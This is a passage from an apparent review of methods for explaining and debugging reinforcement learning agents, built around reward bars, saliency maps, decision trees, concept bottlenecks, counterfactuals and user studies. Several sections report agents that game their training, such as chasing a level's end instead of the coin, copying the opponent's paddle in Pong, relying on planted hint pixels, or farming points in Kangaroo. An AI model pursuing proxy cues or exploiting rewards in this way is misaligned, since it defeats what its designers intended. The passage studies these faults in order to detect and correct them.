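The weight on falling was therefore acceptable as a description of the task but harmful at the start of training. A designer who saw only that the robot stood still could have concluded that the penalty was too high and lowered it permanently, and the robot might then have learned to walk carelessly. MacGlashan and colleagues note that SAC-D eventually learns good policies for both tasks without any of these corrections. They chose the cases to illustrate a workflow, and they had built the agents they were inspecting.

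### Finding the weight that a user has in mind

The robot's figure of 1.14 is best read as a direction and a rough size for the next experiment, rather than as a new setting for the crowding weight, because the component values in the table assume that the robot keeps its present policy after choosing a route. If the designers raise the weight to 1.2 times its old value, the same numbers give 4.2 for the short route and 4.4 for the long one, so the long route wins. But retraining the robot also changes its later behaviour. It might learn to slow down and slip behind the queue, which would reduce the crowding on the short route and make it the better choice again. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since the values describe one learned policy and can't be reweighted to predict what will happen after retraining.

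Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, partly avoid this problem. In their system, a user who disagrees with an action names a better one, and an algorithm looks for the weights under which the user's choice would be at least as good. Many sets of weights would do, so it picks the set closest to the current one, adding up the changes to all the weights:

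$$\min_{\hat{w}}\ \sum_i|\hat{w}_i-w_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\hat{w}}(\text{user's action})\ \ge\ Q^{\hat{w}}(\text{agent's action}),\quad \hat{w}_i\ge 0$$

The agent here is a planner, which chooses its next action by simulating possible futures, so it can recalculate the Q-values for each set of weights it tries. A trained agent would need retraining each time.

Kraske and colleagues give the example of a company with two repair workers and three customer locations. The penalty for an unrepaired fault is 250 points at the first location and 125 at each of the others. With faults at all three, the planner sends both workers to the first. A user might prefer to send one worker to the second. The algorithm calculates that this choice would be as good as the planner's if the weight on the first location fell from 1 to 0.68 and the other weights stayed nearly unchanged. The system could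 then tell the user that they seem to value the first location at about 70% of what the planner does. Kraske and colleagues want to correct users who have misunderstood the goals, but they point out that designers could also use the estimate to correct the planner.

With the fixed numbers in our robot example, the algorithm would again choose the crowding weight under the same rule. Raising that weight from 1 to 1.14 tips the decision with a change of 0.14, while lowering the progress weight from 1 to 0.83 takes a change of 0.17. The difference of 0.03 is a narrow margin for deciding which weight is wrong.

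The estimate also stops as soon as the user's action becomes as good as the agent's, so a dispatcher who thinks crowding should count five times as much would get the same 1.14 as one who wants a slight adjustment. A dispatcher who wants the robot to go round because the kerb at the bus stop breaks parcels would also get 1.14, although the real problem is a missing term for parcel damage. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that one action is too little to determine the user's weights and suggest several rounds of questions. They have not tested the system with users.

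### Comparing agents with different priorities

Designers who have trained several robots with different weights face a related problem. Two robots may act differently because they have different priorities or because one of them is simply worse at the job. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate the two. They collect the states in which two agents choose different actions and let each agent continue for up to ten steps. They treat a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

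- Both agents are confident in their choices, meaning that the best action stands out clearly from the rest.
- They place a similar value on the state in which they disagree.
- Each agent is about as satisfied as the other with where it ends up.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied, the difference is probably one of ability.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane next to another car. A cautious agent had no reward for progress and merged behind the other car. They trained four more agents with progress weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and left the other weights unchanged. Compared with the cautious agent, these had 0, 182, 216 and 927 disagreements of preference. The zero was correct because the agent with a weight of 1 also merged behind, while the other three sped up and merged in front. When both agents had the same reward, or one had too little training,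 the method found no disagreements of preference, although their actions differed in at least 1,800 states in each comparison.

The filter could still miss the bus stop. Our robot is not confident there, since its two routes are worth 5 and 4.5. Gajcin and colleagues' confidence formula would give it a score of 0.62. For a second robot with double the crowding weight and otherwise the same values, the routes would be worth 1 and 4, for a score of 0.95. The average is 0.79, just under the 0.8 that the researchers required, so the filter would discard the one disagreement that the designers need to see.

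The final explanation is a sentence listing which measurements, such as position, heading and speed, one agent prefers to be larger or smaller. An engineer could infer from it that one car prefers to go slower. The researchers did not test the explanations on users, who may not want only the differences. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people generally preferred a complete explanation of a policy to a contrastive one when the complete explanation was at least as short. When the contrastive explanation was much shorter, the study found no significant difference.

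Some agents take the objectives' weights as an input, so a user can ask for more speed or lower energy use without retraining. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to explain which of such an agent's behaviours serve which objective. They record the agent at one setting of the weights, cut the recordings into 20-step segments and group similar segments together. Then they train one imitation of the agent on all the segments, and several more that each leave out one group. If leaving out a group makes the imitation faster but increases its energy use, the behaviour in that group probably saved energy but slowed the agent down.

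This happened with a simulated running robot that gave equal weight to speed and to saving energy. Removing one group of segments, which videos showed to be small, slow hops, raised the imitation's speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. Removing another group, which showed long strides, lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%. The third group fits this pattern less well, because Rajapakse and colleagues also describe it as fast strides, but removing it raised the speed score by 24%.

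Their method explains behaviour over many steps rather than the single decision that reward bars cover. For our robot, it might show that much of its progress comes from squeezing past people. But it explains imitations of the agent, and the one trained on all the running robot's segments already scored about 10% lower on speed than the original, so small effects are hard to trust. At a setting that favoured speed, no group of segments changed either score by more than 5%. The method also needs a new policy for every group, and the researchers have not tested it with users.

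### What laypeople learn from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at a university, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four areas of a map each turn, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing them for damaging friends. One group of participants saw bars for six kinds of reward, another saw saliency maps (which mark the parts of the input that most affected a value), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

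People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone led to a significant improvement. There was a significant difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

The predictions were less encouraging, since accuracy depended heavily on the situation and nobody improved with practice. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants had tried to consider everything on the screen. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At another point, where the agent's choice depended mainly on its own health, everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly.

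The study tested understanding and didn't ask participants to look for faults, but the agent had one. Its bars showed large expected losses from harming friends, even for many actions that attacked enemies, yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues had used decomposed SARSA, so the values still included the effects of random attacks during training. Eight participants noticed that these expected losses were unreasonably large, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen the bars. To correct the fault, they would also have needed to know its cause. A designer who trusted the bars might have mistakenly cut the penalty for harming friends instead of correcting the estimates.

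*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* reports two experiments in which people were shown several agents and asked which of two reward components each agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. One experiment, with 127 participants, used cars on a highway that earned reward for speeding up, changing lanes or keeping to the right. The other, with 159 participants, used Pac-Man. Four groups saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

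Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Pac-Man. Adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities had similar rewards. For one car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars and HIGHLIGHTS judged the priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random moments alone. Even the best group was wrong almost half the time, and a slightly wrong weight would be similarly hard to judge. On the highway, people who saw bars were more accurate than those who did not, but no more confident or satisfied.

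Two details of the design make it harder to judge how much the bars helped. First, the agents used HRA, whose component values need not match what the agent goes on to do. The researchers checked on the highway that using HRA did not reduce the agents' total reward, but that is weak evidence that each bar was accurate. Second, in Pac-Man, they worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed, so the bars came close to showing people the correct answers.

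*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) later found that laypeople ranked agents' priorities better when they saw both the bars and the outcome of an action the agent had rejected than when they saw either alone. Participants in all these studies had to work out what an agent preferred, but they were not told what it should have preferred, so they could not judge whether its weights were wrong.

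### Can laypeople recognise the wrong priorities?

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, gave people a standard for judging a robot's route. The robot had to deliver a package inside a building while keeping down travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as a dollar for every second of travel, and had to decide whether the route was the best one available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with priorities that didn't match the participant's prices.

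All the participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternative routes, each better than the robot's route in one respect. For each alternative, a short text described what the robot would gain and lose by taking it, and said that the robot had rated the gain as not worth the loss. The researchers analysed 297 answers from 99 people.

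The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. People found it harder to judge routes planned with the wrong priorities, and their odds of a correct answer were 0.36 times those for routes that matched the prices. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant would recognise a route planned with the wrong priorities about 44% of the time without the explanations, slightly worse than guessing, and about 75% of the time with them. For routes that matched the prices, the figures are about 68% and 89%.

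People were just as confident about the routes with the wrong priorities as about the others. The explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether or not the route was good. Someone who uses such a robot every day could therefore be mistaken about its priorities without feeling any doubt.

This comes closer to debugging than the studies of reward bars, because participants had to detect a mismatch between what the robot was pursuing and what it should have pursued, though they did not have to say which priority was wrong or by how much. The robot was also a planner with an exact model of the building, so its figures did not contain the errors that a trained agent's estimates can have. Participants also had a price for everything, so they could use a calculator to compare the robot's route with the alternatives. The dispatcher at the bus stop has no such prices and would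 first have to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to spare someone in the queue.

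## What information is the agent relying on?

Reward bars would not reveal that the robot heads for blue awnings instead of reading addresses. Every address on its training streets has a blue awning, so the robot's predictions for progress, crowding and energy are the same either way. To find this fault, people need to know which parts of the camera image affect the robot's choices.

### Full reward from the wrong cue

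In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of fault in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

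This is hard to see from the success rate, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was looking for the coin but lacked the skill to reach it reliably.

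Langosco and colleagues then worked out what the agent was relying on. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next, they let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

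The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Reward bars for agents of this type, such as those MacGlashan and colleagues studied, may not show which cue the actor is following, because the bars come from the critic.

More varied training can prevent the fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training in a maze game needed more variety. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

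But designers can only vary cues they have thought of, and the designers of our robot may never have thought about awnings. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. During training, the agent would have earned the same reward by following either colour or shape.

### How a saliency map is made

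To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes:

1. They choose a point (i, j) in the current image I.
2. They blend in a blurred copy of the image, A(I), around that point. A mask M sets how much of the copy to use and fades out with distance, so the rest of the image stays sharp.
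3. They run the network on both versions and compare the scores it gives to the possible actions.
4. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction and colour the image by the size of the change.

In symbols, with u for the network's action scores:

$$I' = I\odot(1-M_{ij}) + A(I)\odot M_{ij}, \qquad S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2$$

They blur the region because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colours to which the network might react.

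Suppose our robot is outside a café and gives a score of 2.0 to stopping and 0.5 to driving on. If blurring the awning changes these scores to 0.8 and 1.1, the awning's saliency is ½ × (1.2² + 0.6²) = 0.9. If blurring the house number changes them only to 1.9 and 0.5, its saliency is 0.005. The awning would be bright on the map and the house number dark, which is a good reason to suspect the awning. But because the changes are squared, the map doesn't show whether the awning makes the robot stop or drive on.

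### Can people spot an agent that cheats?

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents with a planted fault. They trained agents to copy a strong player's moves in Atari games and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. These pixels encoded the strong player's most likely next move for some agents and were random for the control agents. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

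They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent using hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information. The study's design probably makes the maps look more helpful than they are. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice without maps, so a second look may explain part of the improvement. The hint pixels were also dots with no role in the game, which may have made them seem more suspicious than an awning on a street would. A layperson might think it sensible for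 a delivery robot to look at an awning.

The researchers' own debugging is closer to what an AI expert would do. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and maps of what they looked at suggested that they were tracking the corridors and ignoring the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and found a gap, since an agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They did not go on to correct the agents.

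### Testing what a map seems to show

People who present a saliency map usually also explain why the bright region matters. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers for such explanations and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, spread across 11 papers. Only three had further experimental support. They then trained their own agents and tested three such explanations by changing the game itself rather than blurring pixels.

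In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, so people infer that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel if the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole brick pattern sideways, and found that the tunnel's saliency was weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right.

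Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The agent may have been using the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, which showed that the display affected its play. The saliency of the score hardly changed, however, so a designer could not have told from the maps which changes would do harm.

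The third story was that the Amidar agent paid more attention to enemies as they approached. The researchers got this impression from the saliency maps, but over 1,000 frames they found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Moving the enemies made almost no difference to their saliency either.

These tests show that a plausible explanation can fail a simple check, but they used one type of agent and two games, so they don't show that all 46 claims are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. The CoinRun results support this advice. Langosco and colleagues' saliency maps marked the end wall and occasionally the coin, which left it unclear whether the coin affected the critic's output. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a much clearer answer.

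### Do the maps add anything to a behaviour summary?

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) added saliency maps to short clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents and tested them on 133 people recruited online. The three agents had learned from different rewards. One received the normal game points, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points when a ghost caught it.

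Participants saw either randomly sampled moments or clips chosen by the diversity variant of HIGHLIGHTS, with or without maps. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining a point for each correct object and losing one for each wrong one. They also judged which agent in each pair played better.

| Clips | Average object score | Correct choice of better player |
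|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps, which made no significant difference to either result. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies than those who saw the clips alone, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.088). Anderson and colleagues had found a similarly weak benefit in their strategy game.

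One reason is that the maps mostly marked the area around Pac-Man. They helped people notice that the agents relied on this area, but not that one agent was seeking power pills. Laypeople also found the maps hard to interpret. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, even though it had not yet learned what was important.

People with AI training may benefit more from the maps. Among the 17 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those given HIGHLIGHTS and maps chose the better player in an average of 2.5 of three comparisons, compared with 1.6 for those given HIGHLIGHTS alone. Each group had only four or five of these participants, so a larger study is needed to tell whether the difference is real.

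### Copying a network into a decision tree

A saliency map shows where the agent's information comes from but not what the agent does with it. A policy written as rules shows both. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 that train a readable copy of an existing policy. Half of the copies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

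*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for making these copies. The network first plays the game while the algorithm records each state and the action the network chose. The algorithm trains a decision tree on these records and lets the tree play. The tree makes mistakes and reaches unfamiliar states, so the algorithm adds those states to the data, along with the actions the network would have chosen, and trains a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly in a version of Pong that gave them the positions of objects instead of pixels.

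Part of a tree for our robot might look like this:

```
if metres_to_blue_awning < 2:
    stop_and_deliver()
else:
    drive_towards(blue_awning)
```

A dispatcher who has never programmed could see that the address is missing. An engineer could replace the awning with the address and run the edited version.

Real trees are usually longer than this. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue that VIPER's trees have too many rules to read. Their method limits the number of nodes, lets a question use the difference between two measurements, such as the heights of a paddle and a ball, and writes the tree as a Python program. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, but they could not control two simulated legged robots.

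A tree can score well without copying the network accurately. Some of Kohler and colleagues' programs scored higher than the networks they imitated, so they must have acted differently somewhere. VIPER also weights each state by the gap between the value of the network's chosen action and that of the worst action. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same gap if the agent always takes its highest-valued action. For the robot with the low crowding weight, the gap was 20 at the kerb and 0.5 at the bus stop, so each record from the kerb would count 40 times as much as one from the bus stop.

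A small tree might therefore copy the robot's behaviour at the kerb and get the bus stop wrong. If the tree goes round the queue, a dispatcher who reads it will approve of a robot that still pushes through. (Kohler and colleagues found that trees trained without this weighting scored about as well in Pong, so designers could leave it out.)

The mismatch stops being a problem if the designers discard the network and use the tree to control the agent. Bastani and colleagues intended this, because software can check a tree for faults much more easily than it can check a network. In a simplified Pong, their checker found a situation in which the tree would miss the ball, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A proof from such a checker covers only the tree, so it doesn't apply if the network still controls the agent.

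### Limiting the agent to concepts people know

Designers can also build the agent so that it has to use readable information from the start. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes an agent that does this in three stages. The first turns the image into a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. The second calculates relationships between the objects, such as distance and speed. The third uses a small network to choose an action from these properties and relationships alone. VIPER then converts that network into a decision tree.

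Their Pong agent had a previously unreported fault. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's tree based its decision on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the heights of the two have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can do well in the normal game by copying the opponent.

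The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for their agent and for ordinary networks trained on pixels. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had not revealed this problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. A domain expert could make the same correction by crossing out a word, but the designers would still have to retrain the agent.

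The concepts can also help correct a reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents stay there and punch. The researchers added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, which was already one of the agent's concepts, and the new agents completed the level. For our robot, a dispatcher might ask for a penalty based on "distance to nearest pedestrian".

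Delfosse and colleagues chose the corrections themselves and simulated the expert feedback, so they did not test whether a domain expert would notice the opponent's paddle in the tree. They also extracted the objects from the game's memory, with almost no errors. When they added errors to the objects' positions and hid 5% of the objects, versions of the agent that kept the network instead of the tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a later version that learns to detect objects from the image and chooses actions with a set of rules. Identifying objects is harder for a robot on a street than for either version, because a street contains far more kinds of object than an Atari game.

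### Learning logic rules from behaviour

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn rules that describe an agent's behaviour without changing the agent. People first define the terms the rules may use for actions and features of the environment. An algorithm then searches for combinations of these terms that account for the agent's recorded actions. For our robot, a rule might be "stop if a blue awning is within two metres". A domain expert could help choose the terms and check the rules, but editing a rule would not change the robot.

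The researchers therefore measure the activation rate, which is how well the rules match what the agent does. They calculate it for individual actions, which can reveal errors that are hidden in an overall figure. If queues make up 1% of the robot's journey, rules that are wrong at every queue can still match 99% of its actions. The researchers also measure how much each feature contributes to the rules and how far the rules change during training, among other things. None of these measures involves a user study, so they cannot show whether a dispatcher would understand the rules or find a fault in them.

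The choice of terms can also hide the fault. Suppose the designers define "address" but don't think of "awning". On the training streets, the rule "stop at the address" matches everything the robot does, because each address has an awning. The rule would get a perfect activation rate even though the robot is relying on the awnings. A concept bottleneck avoids this mistake, since an agent that never receives the awning as a concept cannot follow it. With logic rules, the designers would have to compare the rules with the robot's behaviour on a street where the awnings are over the wrong doors.

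## What would have made the agent act differently?

Hanging an awning over the wrong door, or moving the coin as Langosco and colleagues did, can expose a false cue, but designers have to suspect that cue first. Algorithms for counterfactual explanations look for a revealing change themselves and show it to the user. They can change three things:

- A changed state leads the agent to choose another action. Without the awning, the robot would have driven past the café.
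- A changed action leads to another outcome. If the robot had gone round the queue, it would have arrived 20 seconds later and touched nobody.
- A changed history avoids a failure. If the robot had slowed down three steps before the corner, it would not have hit the pushchair.

Researchers can also change the agent's goal, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions, but the result explains the reward more than the policy.

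A changed state can express a reward weight in terms a dispatcher understands. In the earlier example, pushing through the queue was worth 5 points after a crowding penalty of 4, and going round was worth 4.5. Suppose the queue has eight people and each adds half a point to the penalty. With ten people, pushing through would be worth only 4 points, so the robot would go round. A dispatcher who hears that the robot pushes through eight people but not ten can object without knowing that a crowding weight exists.

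### How an algorithm finds a changed state

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, look for the smallest change to an Atari image that makes the agent choose a different action. An existing method that edits pixels directly gave them images that were either unchanged or full of specks like snow. They therefore make the change inside the agent's network and then draw a picture to match:

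1. The agent's network condenses the image into a list of 256 numbers, from which its last layer calculates how likely each action is.
2. An algorithm shifts those numbers as little as possible until the alternative action becomes the most likely one.
3. A second network, the generator, draws an image that fits the new action probabilities. It also receives a description of the original image, from which training has removed the clues to the agent's action, so it has to use the new probabilities.

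If z₀ stands for the original numbers and a′ for the alternative action, the second step solves

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z-z_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a\,\pi(a\mid z)=a'$$

In practice, the search uses a smoother version of this space, because many points in the original do not correspond to any sensible image.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses image translation, the technique that turns photographs of horses into zebras, to change a game state so that the agent would act differently. It sorts recorded states by the action the agent took and trains a generator to turn, for example, a "go left" state into a "go right" state. The result has to look like a real game image and lead to the new action, and translating it back has to restore the original. The method needs only a record of states and actions, so it works without access to the agent's network.

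The researchers also fed the generated images back to the agents to check whether the action changed. Images from their own method produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent, while images from Olson and colleagues' method did so only 17% to 28% of the time. The test may understate both methods' success rates, because these agents normally see four successive frames and the researchers gave them four copies of one. A user looking at one of these images can't tell whether it would produce the intended action.

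### Why it matters whether the agent could get there

Most counterfactual methods were developed for tasks such as image classification, where each decision is independent of the others. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) reviews the obstacles to using them for agents. One is that two states can look almost identical but be many steps apart, or have no route between them. For example, knowing that a robot would have delivered its parcel from two metres to the left is little help if there is a canal in between.

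Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search through states that the agent can reach from its present one. Their algorithm builds a tree of possible action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$L=\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S$$

R is the number of actions in the sequence. F is one minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself, so it penalises detours that the agent is unlikely to make. S is the probability that chance events stop the agent from choosing the alternative action at the end of the sequence. The three weights set how much each term matters.

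On a small grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon, all of RACCER's examples obeyed the rules and led to the alternative action. Of GANterfactual-RL's examples, 76% obeyed the rules and 58% led to the alternative action. But RACCER found an example in only 75% of cases. In 80 of the 123 cases where it found none, a well-trained agent would never take the alternative action, so a generator that always produces an image would have produced a misleading one.

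The same trade-off appears in a more realistic task. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains an agent that uses 38 measurements, such as weather and shortages, to decide how to move bicycles between five hire stations. GANterfactual-RL produced plausible states 82% of the time, and the rest broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. All the states from three versions of RACCER were plausible. GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training but produced each example in under a millisecond, whereas the versions of RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per example.

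A user who wants advice needs a reachable example, but requiring realism can also hide a fault from a designer looking for a false cue. No reachable state on the robot's training streets separates the address from the awning, and a generator that learned from images of those streets would probably remove the awning and the house number together. An unrealistic street with the awning over the wrong door would expose the robot's reliance on the awning, so the designer may need an example that the robot could never reach.

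### How to change an action or a history

Changing an action is easier, because the simulator can generate what happens next. COViz, a method from Amitai and colleagues, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps, and shows the result next to what the agent really did. It shows the moments where the agent's estimated future reward differs most between the ends of the two paths.

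COViz has two weaknesses for debugging. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it may skip the bus stop, because the robot values both routes about equally. If a user asks to see the bus stop anyway, the robot may take one forced step to the side, then turn back and push through the queue as before. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that agents can often undo a single changed action, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Saulières counts six works that compare whole sequences, and in some of them the user proposes the alternative.

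An algorithm can explain a failure by searching for earlier actions that would have avoided it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car crash that has two possible explanations: the car would have been safe in the left lane, or in the right lane. Only the right lane is useful advice, because another vehicle was blocking the left one. ACTER starts with slightly altered copies of the actions that led to the failure. It replays each copy with the same random events and keeps those that avoid the failure, then combines and alters them over several rounds. It favours changes that are few, small and recent, and that still work when the random events differ.

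In a simulated highway task, ACTER searched back over five actions and found ways to avoid 89% of 247 crashes, with more than two alternatives per crash on average. The best of five simpler methods changed an action the agent had been uncertain about, and it found ways to avoid 53%. ACTER's alternatives also prevented the crash in about 85% of simulations where the other drivers behaved differently.

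### Can laypeople find an agent's blind spot?

Olson and colleagues tested their images on a real fault. In Space Invaders, the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. The researchers trained one normal agent and one that could not see its own ship because they had masked that part of the screen. They had first tried other blind spots, but these were too obvious. For example, an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding. The agent that could not see its ship scored about as well as the normal one, and people could not tell which it was by watching them play.

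The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. Each played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. After learning that one agent had a faulty sensor, they said which agent it was and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation contained the original image, the changed image and a version with the differences highlighted. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. After seeing a chart that summarized their ticks, they answered the original questions again.

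Half of the participants saw generated images. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million as the closest match in which the agent had taken a different action.

| | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent, video only | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent, with explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the blind spot, video only | 0% | 0% |
| Named the blind spot, with explanations | 60% | 17% |

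If a second attempt or the summary chart had been enough to improve people's answers, the group shown real frames should have improved too. That group fell from 63% to 47%, which could be due to chance but was clearly not a gain. Even the closest real frame often differed from the original in many ways, such as having far more aliens, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. A separate group of 30 people rated the generated images less realistic than the real ones, with an average of 4.00 out of 6 compared with 4.97, so keeping the change small mattered more than realism in this task.

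The zeros are surprising because random guessing would get both answers right about one time in eight. The videos probably steered people away from the ship, the object they would least expect a player to fail to see.

It is also odd that people learned so much from images that, by Huber and colleagues' measure, changed these two agents' actions less than a fifth of the time. Huber and colleagues' explanation is that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's images, while other objects often changed, so people could find the blind spot just by noticing what stayed the same, whether or not the other changes were correct.

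### Does understanding an agent help people choose one?

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with three Pac-Man agents. Two had the same rewards as in the saliency-map study (game points and power pills), and the third earned a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. The average score, out of three, was 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with images from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL.

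The gap between 0.80 and 1.65 is large, but exclusions may have widened it. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and dropped those who never opened an explanation. This rule could not apply to the group that was given no explanations. That group kept all 30 people, while the GANterfactual-RL group kept 23.

Participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted points, and which if they wanted to survive. Neither kind of image improved these choices. To choose well, people had to understand both the game and the agent. An aggressive Pac-Man can eat blue ghosts and score more than one that survives longer, though many people assume that surviving longer means scoring more. People who saw no explanations were significantly more satisfied than those who saw images from the older method, and some participants complained about visual flaws in both kinds of image.

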